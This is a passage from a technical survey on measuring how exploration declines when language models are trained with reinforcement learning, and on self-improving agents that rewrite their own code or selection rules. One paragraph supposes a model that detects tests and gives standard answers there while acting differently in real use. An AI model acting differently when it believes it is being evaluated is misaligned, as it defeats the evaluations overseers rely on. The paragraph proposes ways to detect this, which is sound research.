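Suppose a model uses eight methods to answer a problem. Two are correct, and each accounts for 20% of its answers. The other six are wrong and account for 10% each. After training, each correct method accounts for 45% of the answers, and the six wrong ones share the remaining 10% equally. Entropy over the eight methods falls from 2.03 to 1.13 nats, although the two correct methods are still equally common.

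The split of average token entropy between right and wrong answers has a counterpart for complete answers, which Yu and colleagues also give. It has an extra term at the start:

H = h(p) + p·H₊ + (1 − p)·H₋

Here p is again the success rate, and H₊ and H₋ now measure the variety among correct and wrong answers. The extra term, h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct. In the example:

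| Part of the entropy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Variety among correct answers, times p | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Variety among wrong answers, times 1 − p | 1.08 | 0.18 |
| Total | 2.03 | 1.13 |

H₊ is 0.69 both before and after training. If one method had produced 95% of the correct answers after training, H₊ would have dropped to 0.20.

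The control is to measure variety separately among correct answers, as Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues did in *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026). They sampled up to 32 responses per question from several versions of Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron models, about 26,000 responses in all. For each question they calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many really different responses a set contains. They put the similarity of every pair of responses in a matrix, divided the matrix by the number of responses, and raised e to the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. A set of identical responses scores 1, and ten responses with nothing in common score 10. Two responses with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38.

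In all three model families, base models gave more varied responses than the versions tuned to follow instructions. But much of the base models' variety came from wrong answers, especially in Nemotron, while the tuned models showed little difference in variety between right and wrong answers. Comparing all responses can therefore exaggerate how much useful variety later training removes.

Group size may account for part of the gap in scores between right and wrong answers. A group's score can't exceed its number of responses, so 4 correct answers can score at most 4, while 28 wrong ones could score up to 28. Choraria and colleagues scored every group with at least two responses. Scoring the same number of responses from each group would be a stricter test.

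Counting the different correct answers has the opposite flaw, because a more accurate model has more chances to produce each one. In the example, eight attempts find an average of 1.66 of the two correct methods before training and 1.98 after it. The count can even rise while variety falls. Suppose 10% of answers were correct before training, split equally between the two methods, and 90% were correct afterwards, split 95 to 5. The average count would almost double, from 0.67 to 1.31.

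d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this by calculating the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

D = 1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. This pairwise diversity stays at 0.5 in the first example and falls from 0.5 to 0.095 in the second. They measured it in Qwen2.5-3B before and after training, on five kinds of task and with three algorithms. It fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and a higher success rate alone can't produce that result.

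The mix of problems can still change. Measuring pairwise diversity on a problem requires at least two correct answers, so harder problems that an earlier checkpoint couldn't solve may qualify once the model improves. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison on only the problems that qualify at both checkpoints.

### Updates that lower entropy without learning

Training with random rewards shows how the algorithm itself affects entropy. If every attempt has a 50% chance of counting as correct, whatever its content, the rewards contain no information about which answers are good. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that entropy changed under these rewards, although the covariance formula predicts that it will stay level on average. The prediction fails because the formula ignores the limits that common algorithms put on each update.

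Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. An upper limit of 20% holds back rare tokens but not dominant ones, since a token that starts at 95% can never grow by 20%. The lower limit protects rare tokens from large decreases.

When both limits were 20%, the upper one had the larger effect, and random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The effect depends on one token being much more likely than the others at most positions. In a Qwen model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues started from a network with random weights, which gives all tokens almost equal probability, entropy stayed roughly constant.

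To isolate the effect of the limits within a single update, they also copied a model that had already received one update, then gave each copy the same second update with different limits switched on. On the same text, the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006 nats.

When entropy falls in a random-reward run, the model really has become more predictable, but not because it explored and found something better to repeat. Repeating a training run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings shows roughly how much decline to expect from the algorithm alone.

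Park and colleagues switched off the upper limit in a pair of experiments. Entropy rose under random rewards and fell under real ones, though the two experiments used models of different sizes. They attribute the fall to training against incorrect reasoning. Even a decline that occurs only with real rewards may therefore come largely from the loss of incorrect answers, so researchers still need to measure the correct answers separately.

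Random rewards can also change a model's abilities. Chen and colleagues found that these rewards improved test scores in some Qwen, Llama and QwQ models, while other researchers have reported no consistent gain or even a loss. A study should therefore track accuracy in the control run as well.

This control can miss another effect. Some systems generate answers from only the most probable tokens, such as the top 20, but calculate updates as if any token could have appeared. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters under this mismatch. Entropy fell when they left overlong answers out of the update and rose when they counted those answers as failures. The two trends differed by about 0.021 nats per step, which is large for a model whose entropy started at about 0.30 nats. When the model could draw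 any token, the difference shrank to 3% of that.

The direction of the drift depends partly on whether long answers earn lower rewards than short ones. Random rewards don't depend on length, so a random-reward run could show little drift even if the real run has a lot. A better control calculates the updates with the same restricted probabilities that generated the answers, which reduced the difference to 4%. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, 7 of the 55 training recipes and reports that disclosed their sampling settings had an uncorrected mismatch.

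### Wording and ideas

A model can lose variety in wording while keeping its variety of ideas. Yu and colleagues separate the two by dividing the entropy of correct answers into variety between strategies and variety within each strategy. If a model starts writing every algebraic proof in one style and every geometric proof in another, only the variety within each strategy falls.

Researchers had a language model group correct answers by strategy and checked its groupings against human judgements. They then calculated an effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the entropy of the strategies' shares. Two equally common strategies give 2, while a split of 95 to 5 gives 1.22. Training with GTPO drove token entropy almost to zero, but the 3-billion-parameter model kept 84% of its original effective number of strategies and the 7-billion-parameter model kept 86%. Models trained with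 the other methods kept between 89% and nearly 100%.

Token entropy was therefore a misleading measure of how much the range of strategies had shrunk. But the percentage remaining can also be high after a collapse. A model that starts with an effective number of 1.25 strategies and drops to one still retains 80%, so studies should report the starting number too.

Other measures of meaning can also miss differences between responses. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses semantic entropy, which groups responses that mean the same thing before calculating entropy. For maths problems, the paper groups responses by final answer, so two different proofs of the same result count as identical.

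Suppose the two correct methods in the first example lead to the same answer and the six wrong ones lead to six different answers. Semantic entropy then falls from 1.75 to 0.50, whether both correct methods remain or one disappears and the other takes its share. Semantic entropy is more useful for measuring how consistently a model answers a problem, and Cao and colleagues use it that way to order training problems from easy to hard.

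Choraria and colleagues compared responses by the words they contained and by a second model's numerical representation of their meaning. Base models' responses were more varied on both measures, so differences in phrasing are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But neither measure establishes that two responses use different methods.

Tasks whose solutions a program can identify give the clearest evidence, but researchers still have to decide which solutions count as different. In the tests by d'Aliberti and colleagues, two Python functions count as the same solution if they return the same values for a fixed list of inputs, even if their code is different. In an arithmetic puzzle, two calculations with the same result can count as different. Researchers can repeat their analysis with broader and narrower definitions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tried broader ones, most of the benefits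 of a training method meant to preserve variety remained, but the Python results were more sensitive to the definition.

### Sampling temperature

Testing every checkpoint at the same temperature can also mislead, because training may change what a given temperature does. Suppose training doubles all of a model's logits. At temperature 1, the model now behaves as it used to at temperature 0.5, so its entropy is lower, but raising the temperature to 2 restores the original probabilities exactly. If training had instead changed the ratios between logits differently at different points in the answer, no single temperature would restore the original probabilities.

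Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing each checkpoint at several temperatures and comparing the results at equal accuracy. In this invented example, two training runs look the same at temperature 1:

| Checkpoint | Temperature | Accuracy | Pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 45% | 0.50 |
| After run A | 1.0 | 60% | 0.30 |
| After run A | 1.4 | 45% | 0.49 |
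| After run B | 1.0 | 60% | 0.30 |
| After run B | 1.4 | 45% | 0.35 |

Run A made the model favour its most likely answers more strongly. A user can recover almost all the lost variety by raising the temperature, but loses the gain in accuracy. Run B removed variety that a higher temperature doesn't restore. The models studied by Yue and colleagues and by Zhou and Li were closer to run B, since changing the sampling settings recovered only part of the lost coverage.

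Researchers can also match accuracy by giving more accurate models harder problems. d'Aliberti and colleagues adjusted task difficulty until larger models succeeded about as often as a small one did on the easiest level. Researchers could compare checkpoints in the same way, without the random errors that a high temperature causes. The harder problems would need a similar range of valid solutions, because otherwise the problems themselves could change how varied the answers are.

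Very low and very high sampling temperatures both distort measurements. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), which examined how uncertainty changes over the steps of a single answer, found that low temperatures led to underestimates of the model's uncertainty and high ones added unrelated noise. Answers whose entropy fell steadily were correct more often than other answers at all four temperatures tested, but the gap varied from 14 to 23 percentage points.

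Restoring entropy doesn't necessarily restore useful exploration. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested a search method in which responses became less varied over time. Raising the temperature whenever entropy dropped below its initial value prevented this loss of variety but didn't significantly improve performance.

### Too few attempts

A rare solution can look extinct when a model has merely become less likely to produce it. If its probability falls from 5% to 1%, the chance of seeing it at least once depends on the number of attempts:

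| Attempts | Chance of seeing it at 5% | Chance of seeing it at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 8% |
| 32 | 81% | 28% |
| 512 | almost 100% | 99% |

With 32 attempts, about two thirds of such solutions would seem to have disappeared, while with 512 hardly any would. Each result is correct for a user who makes that many attempts, but neither shows how fast the underlying probability fell. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) attributes a drop in its models' success rates to correct solutions becoming less frequent, and finds a much smaller change in which problems the models could solve.

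Small samples also bias entropy estimates downward. Suppose a model uses two correct methods equally often, so the true entropy is 0.69. With only two correct answers to measure, half the time both use the same method and the estimate is 0, and half the time they use different methods and the estimate is 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. A later checkpoint that gives more correct answers has a less biased estimate, and this change in bias can hide a real loss of variety.

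Pairwise diversity can be estimated without this bias by calculating the share of pairs of correct answers that contain two different solutions. If seven of ten correct answers use one method and three use another, 21 of the 45 possible pairs are mixed, giving 0.47. Putting the observed shares of 0.7 and 0.3 into the formula gives only 0.42. In the experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues, going from 8 to 32 attempts changed pairwise diversity by no more than 0.01 in the runs they checked.

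More attempts can also confirm that a model's answers are concentrated on a few solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol. In several kinds of task, the number of different solutions levelled off far below the known total. On Python problems with several hundred valid solutions on average, the model found between one and four. The researchers didn't have the model's earlier checkpoints, so these results don't show how much of the concentration came from reinforcement learning.

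### Answer length and the choice of problems

Average token entropy falls when a model adds predictable text. Suppose a 200-token solution contains ten places where the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, and every other token is certain. The average is 0.035 nats. If the model learns to add 200 tokens of routine checking, the average drops to 0.017, even though the same ten choices remain.

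Researchers can hold length constant by measuring every checkpoint on the same text. Wang and colleagues sampled one answer to each of 64 held-out problems from the initial model, then calculated how uncertain each later checkpoint was about every token of those answers. A later model might rarely write such text itself, so it is also useful to measure its entropy on its own new answers, along with their length.

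A limit on answer length can make coverage appear to fall when it hasn't. In tests by Choraria and colleagues, the base version of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model solved 93% of problems within 16 attempts, but the later version solved only 50%. The later version often reached its limit of about 11,000 tokens before finishing, so the gap is weak evidence that it could no longer find the solutions. A study should report how many answers hit the limit and repeat the test with a higher limit.

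The choice of test problems also affects the measurement. A model may have memorised answers to problems it met in training and repeat them, while still varying its approach to new ones. Chen and colleagues describe evidence that Qwen's maths models had already seen parts of MATH500, a widely used test. Exploration therefore needs to be measured on new problems. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell along similar curves on four maths tests separate from the training problems, so the decline they measured was not confined to familiar problems. These tests don't show whether it extended beyond maths.

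If a problem has only one reasonable method, pairwise diversity is zero at every checkpoint because the model has no other method to find. The maximum is 0.5 with two valid solutions and 0.8 with five. A test of declining variety needs to use the same problems at every checkpoint, and those problems need several known solutions. It should also include problems hard enough that accuracy doesn't reach 100% early in the run.

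A model that can detect tests, and has learned in training that they reward standard answers, might also give such answers in tests while trying unusual approaches in ordinary work. Later checkpoints may detect tests more reliably, so this effect could grow over the run and look like a decline in exploration. Researchers can check for it by presenting the same problem both as an exam question and as part of a realistic job, and by comparing the results with records of actual use.

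### A protocol for measuring decline

A study designed to measure how fast exploration declines could combine these controls as follows:

1. **Fix the problems before training.** Use at least a few hundred new problems, each with several solutions that a program can identify, at more than one level of difficulty. Present some of them as ordinary work.
2. **Save evenly spaced checkpoints.** The interval should be much shorter than the expected half-life. In the 11 models that Cui and colleagues trained, average entropy halved in about 106 steps at first, so a checkpoint every 25 steps would give about four readings per half-life.
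3. **Repeat the whole run with at least five random seeds.** A seed sets the chance events in a run, such as the order of the problems and the tokens drawn.
4. **Run two controls for each seed.** In one, shuffle the rewards among the attempts at each problem, so that the number of rewarded attempts stays the same but the rewards no longer depend on quality. In the other, leave the weights unchanged and repeat the measurements on new samples.
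5. **Take several measurements at each checkpoint.** Record accuracy, answer length, entropy on fixed text, pairwise diversity among correct answers, and solution coverage with several hundred attempts. Repeat the tests of variety at four or more temperatures.
6. **Compare the model's choices with an ideal learner's.** Have each checkpoint play slot-machine games, and give Thompson sampling or an upper-confidence-bound rule the same record of past plays before each choice.
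7. **Fit more than one curve.** Compare an exponential decline with one proportional to 1/t and with one that levels off above zero, and test each on later checkpoints that the fit did not use.

Early trends can reverse, which is a reason to keep measuring after the first sharp fall. In one run reported in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, the chance of solving a problem within ten attempts partly recovered between steps 200 and 400 but never returned to its level at step 50.

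The uncertainty on a fitted rate should come from differences between seeds, as in the analysis by Wang and colleagues. If five runs with different seeds give half-lives of 90, 110, 130, 160 and 210 steps, their geometric mean is 134 steps, and a 95% confidence interval, calculated on the logarithms, is 89 to 202 steps. Thousands of answers from a single run could give a much narrower interval, but it would describe only that run.

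A fall in variety among correct answers would be evidence of real decline if it were larger than in either control. Suppose pairwise diversity starts at 0.60, then drops to 0.30 with real rewards and to 0.50 with shuffled rewards, but stays at 0.60 when the weights don't change. The update rule could then account for about a third of the fall seen with real rewards, and the rest would need another explanation. This split is approximate because the two trained models develop differently.

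The remaining fall would count as real if it appeared in nearly every seed, on new problems, under more than one definition of what makes two solutions different, and at equal accuracy across the range of temperatures. Even then, the model might still be able to complete the missing solutions when given their opening steps, in which case it would have stopped using them without losing the ability. A real decline would be too fast only if the model also tried uncertain options less often than the ideal learner with the same record and the same number of rounds left.

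## Exploration in systems that train or rewrite themselves

In an ordinary training run, engineers choose the problems, the sampling temperature and the update rule before the run starts. In a self-improving loop, software makes some of these choices. In the simplest loops, a model trains on a selection of its own answers. Some newer systems keep the language model's weights fixed and rewrite the code and tools around it, and others run a second model's entire training process.

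In most of these systems, the designers still set the amount of exploration. The clearest exception is Hyperagents, a 2026 system that in one experiment could rewrite its own rule for choosing what to build on next. Its developers did not report how its rate of exploration changed over time.

### Nine rounds of training on selected answers

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, tracked exploration in a model that trained on its own answers. They started from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned it on worked solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems. They then repeated three steps:

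1. The model writes 32 solutions to each training problem, at temperature 1.
2. A program scores the solutions and keeps those above a threshold.
3. The model trains on the solutions that remain for 500 steps.

The run lasted nine rounds, or 4,500 steps, whereas earlier loops of this kind had usually stalled after three to five. Unlike GRPO, the loop never trains the model against its mistakes. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a similar restriction left very little entropy, so this loop could be expected to lose variety quickly.

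Zeng and colleagues measured variety as the share of distinct equations among the correct solutions. They also measured the chance that 32 attempts include at least a given number of distinct correct solutions. If that number is one, the measure is ordinary pass@32.

When the program checked only the final answer, the share of different equations fell steeply. The chance of finding several different correct solutions rose at first and then fell, and pass@32 ended close to that of a model trained only on the original worked solutions. Accuracy with one attempt kept improving, but by less and less.

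Part of the steep fall could be an artefact, because a more accurate model produces more correct solutions, and more of them will repeat a method even if the model's mix of methods doesn't change. If a model uses five methods equally often, five correct solutions will contain 3.4 different methods on average, or 67% of the number of solutions, while 20 correct solutions will contain 4.9, or 25%.

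A second version of the loop suggests the artefact isn't the whole explanation. In it, another model also graded every step of each solution, and variety held up. In the main experiments, the two versions finished with almost the same accuracy on MATH, 23.0% and 23.2%, so accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference in variety.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that checking only final answers favours similar lines of reasoning, while grading the steps selects good reasoning of different kinds. But the filter that used step grades was also looser, and the extra solutions it kept may themselves have preserved some variety. It scored each solution by its lowest step grade, between −1 and 1, plus 1 if the final answer was right, and kept every solution that scored above zero. Nearly all solutions with correct answers therefore passed, along with those that had wrong answers but positive grades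 for every step.

### Resetting the temperature every round

B-STaR, the method that the paper proposes, adjusts the loop's settings at the start of each round. It tries sampling temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2 and a range of score thresholds on a small set of training problems (600 in the maths experiments). For each problem it calculates a balance score:

balance = min(c/c\*, 1) × c/s

s is the number of solutions that pass the threshold, c is the number of different correct solutions among them, and c\* is the target number for each problem (6 in the maths experiments). The first factor penalises too few correct solutions, and the second penalises wrong or repeated ones.

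Suppose the model writes 64 solutions, including 16 different correct ones. Keeping only two of the correct solutions gives a balance of 0.33, and keeping all 64 gives 0.25. A threshold that keeps eight solutions, six of them correct, gives 0.75. The software picks the temperature and threshold with the highest average balance and uses them for the whole round.

The temperature the system chose rose during training, from 0.5 in the first round to 0.8 in the second and 1.1 by the fifth, where it stayed in all but one of the later rounds. Zeng and colleagues explain that a weak model needs a low temperature to produce correct solutions at all, while a stronger one needs a higher temperature to keep them varied. Training had made the model's answers more predictable, and the higher temperature partly offset this, so the rise doesn't mean that the model explored more over time.

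The main experiments used 64 solutions per problem instead of 32:

| Method | MATH, one attempt | MATH, pass@32 | MATH, at least 4 different correct solutions in 32 | GSM8K, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original worked solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% | 36.6% |
| Loop, final answers checked | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Loop, steps also graded | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% | 46.8% |
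| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% | 53.8% |

The timing of the adjustments seems to matter. When Zeng and colleagues used B-STaR's final settings from the first round, accuracy on MATH was only 18.2%. They also tried a grid of other fixed settings, and none did as well as B-STaR. Adjusting only the temperature gave 25.0%, and adjusting only the threshold gave 24.6%.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The MATH test had 500 problems, so B-STaR's lead of 4.6 points over the loop with graded steps amounts to 23 problems. With a stronger base model, Llama-3.1-8B, B-STaR led the best alternative by one point on MATH and 1.4 points on GSM8K.

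B-STaR chooses the temperature automatically, but the language model has no part in that choice. The designers wrote the balance score, decided how many correct solutions to aim for and listed the temperatures to try.

Later research extended the self-training loop to other parts of the process. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang et al., 2026) describes ExIt, a method that can start from a single task and train a model to keep improving its own attempts. The paper reports that adding explicit exploration mechanisms sustains a greater diversity of tasks, so here too the designers supply the exploration. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses loops that improve a model without outside feedback, and proves that the limits of a single update depend critically on how good the initial model is.

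### Agents that edit their own code

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system is a programming agent that repeats this cycle:

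1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions of the agent.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 cycles, the best version solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, up from 20% for the original. The agent's language model kept the same weights throughout, so it could not narrow the way models do during reinforcement learning. Any narrowing had to come from the choice of parents or from the code the agent wrote.

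The designers fixed the rule for choosing parents, and the agent could not edit it. A version's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working versions it has directly produced (its children). In a simplified form of the rule, a version's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. A version that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, while one that scores 30% and has two children gets 0.10 and is twice as likely to become the next parent. Every version keeps some chance of selection, and neither the score nor the number of children depends on how much of the run remains.

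The archive helped because two ancestors of the best version, from cycles 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Descendants of each went on to beat every earlier version. A system that always built on its highest scorer would have abandoned both branches.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, so each new version started from the latest one that could still edit code. It did worse on both programming benchmarks because one bad edit held back every later version.

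Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, repeated this test in a successor system that can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself. They gave it two jobs. It had to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and it had to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median test scores over five runs of 100 cycles, with 95% confidence intervals:

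| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0 (0–0.560) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Archive, but a fixed improvement procedure | 0 (0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The wide intervals suggest that some runs made good progress without an archive, so removing it made success unreliable but not impossible. The scores of zero are also less meaningful than they look, because the starting agent failed on paper decisions by giving its answers in the wrong format, and part of the full system's gain came from correcting this.

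The plot of the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress shows the average score, the best score and the scores along the winning line of descent. Neither these scores nor the size of the archive measures variety, since an archive can fill up with near-copies. The system's family tree shows that a single version, number 24, led to a burst of later innovations. This could mean that the population became concentrated on one design, but testing that would require measuring how much the versions differ in each generation.

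The robot task gives some indirect evidence. The goal was to raise the robot's body as high as possible, which jumping does better than standing tall. The full Hyperagents system almost always found reward functions that made the robot jump. A Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to the same tasks often found only reward functions that made it stand tall, although it also had an archive. An archive therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will move beyond a mediocre solution.

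Other successors differ in what they change. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) singles out Hyperagents and Gödel Agent because they can also edit the procedure that makes the edits.

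### A system that rewrote its own exploration rule

Hyperagents kept the parent-selection rule fixed in its main experiments. A smaller experiment started with a rule that chose parents at random and let the system rewrite it. The newest version of the agent chose the parents for each cycle, so any change to the rule took effect immediately.

In all five runs, the system replaced random choice within the first few cycles. It wrote variants of the upper-confidence-bound rule that give each version a score of

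test score + w × √(ln(N + 1) / (c + 1))

where c is the version's number of children, N is the total number of children so far and w sets the weight on exploration. The rule is a textbook method, so the language model inside the agent probably recalled it from its training data.

This formula raises the bonus for a neglected version as the run continues, so the system can return to branches it had stopped exploring. The formula that Chen and colleagues' trained model wrote in slot-machine games does not raise the bonus in this way.

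Later rules added bonuses for diversity and recency. In several runs, the systems also wrote rules that raise exploration when progress stalls. One such rule multiplied the weight on exploration by 1.4 if the variance of the scores fell below 0.01.

However, the self-written rules may not have been better than random choice. The average test score over the two jobs was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with self-written rules and 0.532 with the designers' rule, and chance could explain all these differences. Zhang and colleagues think the self-written rules were too complex and too sensitive to their settings. Diagrams of the archives show the system focusing increasingly on promising versions, which suggests that exploration declined, but the researchers did not report how quickly.

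In the main experiments, the system also wrote itself a schedule. The software gave it the number of cycles remaining, and it added code that changed its own instructions based on that number. The instructions called for fundamental changes when more than five cycles remained, refinements when three to five remained, and cautious, high-confidence fixes when two or fewer remained. In a run of 100 cycles, this schedule would call for fundamental changes for about 95 cycles and turn cautious only at the end, so measurements from the first 90 cycles would not show the change.

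A system could carry a schedule of this kind over to new tasks, because the schedule is part of its procedure for making improvements. When the researchers transferred only that procedure to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems, the median score rose by 0.62 over 50 cycles, compared with 0.10 when they transferred only the code for solving the old tasks.

The system also wrote code to detect one kind of collapse in its own output, which flags a version when one answer dominates. One version accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After the system corrected the imbalance, accuracy rose to 63%. This code monitored only the system's answers, but similar code could monitor the variety of the changes it tries.

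### An agent that trains other models

AutoTrainess is an agent that runs the training of another model from start to finish. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave it one graphics processor and ten hours to improve a small base model on a given benchmark. The agent decides what to try next. The designers supply tools for preparing data, training, evaluating, logging and planning, and they keep the training software fixed.

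They counted a trial each time the agent passed a newly trained model on for evaluation, and treated the number of trials as a measure of exploration. As a measure of exploitation, they counted the improvements that the agent kept. They then removed the sets of tools one at a time. The scores are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over seven benchmarks with more weight on the harder ones:

| Tools | Trials | Lasting improvements | Improvements per trial | Score |
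|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111 | 7 | 6.3% | 32.6 |
| No data tools | 95 | 4 | 4.2% | 29.1 |
| No training tools | 58 | 7 | 12.1% | 20.2 |
| No evaluation tools | 70 | 4 | 5.7% | 24.0 |
| No logging and planning tools | 30 | 2 | 6.7% | 24.1 |
| Command line only | 86 | 5 | 5.8% | 26.7 |

Without the training tools, the agent made about half as many trials and still found seven lasting improvements, but it also had the lowest score. The extra trials may not have been wasted, because counting improvements ignores their size, and seven small gains can be worth less than two large ones. With so few improvements, chance could also easily explain the difference between 6.3% and 12.1%.

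The number of trials is also a crude measure of exploration. By that measure, an agent that ran the same training recipe 50 times with tiny changes and learned very little would have explored more than one that tried ten unrelated methods.

Yu and colleagues also had a language model label what the agent did in each two-hour block. The agent made plans based on the untrained model's results 18 times in the first block and never again. It created new training data 19 times in the first block, 40 in the second and 36 in the third. It first tried training on preferences between pairs of answers in the second block, where it did so seven times, and did so 12 times in the third. Later it spent more effort diagnosing the remaining failures. The range of methods therefore widened in the middle of the run instead of shrinking steadily from the start.

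Once the agent had a good model, it usually built on it, continuing from an earlier checkpoint 322 times and restarting from the base model 133 times. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, since continuing is a much faster way to test an idea. But this habit resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive, and a checkpoint that has already lost entropy may be harder to train further, as Petrenko and colleagues found with GRPO.

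The agent also persisted with methods that seldom worked. It used gentler versions of earlier training, with fewer steps or a lower learning rate, 119 times, but only 5 of those uses coincided with an improvement. Choosing data similar to the benchmark coincided with an improvement in 8 of 26 uses. An agent choosing optimally from these rates would shift towards selecting similar data, but the comparison is unfair to gentler training if the agent used it mostly late in the run, when improvements were harder to find.

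### Whether anyone has tracked a self-chosen rate

None of these studies let a system choose its own rate of exploration and then tracked that rate. The B-STaR experiments recorded the temperature in every round, but a search procedure chose it to maximise a score the designers had written. The Hyperagents experiment let the system write the rule for exploration, but reported only final scores and samples of code. The AutoTrainess records follow the agent's behaviour over time, but don't show whether the agent was trying something uncertain or repeating something familiar.

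Researchers could probably recover the missing curve for Hyperagents from its released experiment logs. They could apply each version's selection rule to the archive as it stood then, and calculate the probability that the rule would pick something other than the highest scorer. Repeating this for every cycle in all five runs would show whether self-chosen exploration declined, and how fast.

In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that agents will need this kind of control over their own learning. They say current self-improvement processes are often rigid and generalise poorly to new tasks, and they call for agents that can evaluate and adapt how they learn.

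### Edits that undermine later learning

A system that controls its own learning could also damage its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, proved that edits that increase a system's utility now can destroy the conditions that guarantee it can learn later. They published the final version in 2026 as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

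The theorem concerns a learner's capacity, meaning how many different patterns its family of possible models can fit. One measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible set of yes-or-no labels. If a learner classifies points on a line by whether a polynomial of degree d is positive or negative there, the VC dimension is d + 1. A learner with 100 examples and polynomials of degree 99 can match any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything.

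For a learner with capacity K and m examples, the error on new cases exceeds the best that its family can achieve by at most roughly

√(K/m)

leaving out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 examples, this is 0.10 if K is 10 and 0.32 if K is 100. If K is 1,000 it is 1, which guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

The theorem states that the guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if there is a fixed upper limit on the capacity of every model family the system's edits can reach. A large enough set of examples ensures learning under such a limit, whatever the data look like, but without one, no number of examples is enough for all the families the system might adopt.

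A companion result describes how a system could lose the guarantee by pursuing its own utility:

1. The system accepts an edit whenever it can prove that the edit raises its utility immediately.
2. Its utility never falls when it fits its present data better, and it includes a bonus for greater capacity.
3. An edit that increases capacity and fits the present data is always available.
4. The system therefore accepts one such edit after another, and its capacity grows without limit.

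Wang and colleagues point out that any policy that permits unlimited growth in capacity loses the guarantee, so the main theorem doesn't need the capacity bonus, which may look contrived. The short-sighted acceptance rule matters more, because the realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues judges edits by their later consequences and could refuse one that it expected to harm its learning.

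The proofs also assume that all examples come independently from one fixed source, and they deal with only one kind of edit at a time. But an exploring system chooses some of its own data, and a loop like B-STaR's selects data by whether the answers are correct. Wang and colleagues warn that the guarantees may fail under such selection unless the learner corrects for it. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover most systems that researchers have built.

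The proposed safeguard, Two-Gate, accepts an edit only if it clearly reduces error on separate validation data and keeps capacity below a limit set by the amount of training data. In a numerical experiment on edits to the model family, Two-Gate accepted a few early edits and then levelled off at a test loss of 0.350, while a system without the safeguard kept editing and ended at 0.409. In another experiment, the model family stayed the same but the system could keep training for longer. A preset limit on the total size of the updates kept the gap between training and test results small. Without the limit, the gap was larger and lasting.

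Modern neural networks often generalise well despite having far more capacity than this theory recommends. Wang and colleagues reply that a single oversized model may do well, but hundreds of successive expansions accumulate risk. Their experiments show that such damage can happen, but a system that loses a guarantee covering every possible source of data won't necessarily fail on the data it is given.

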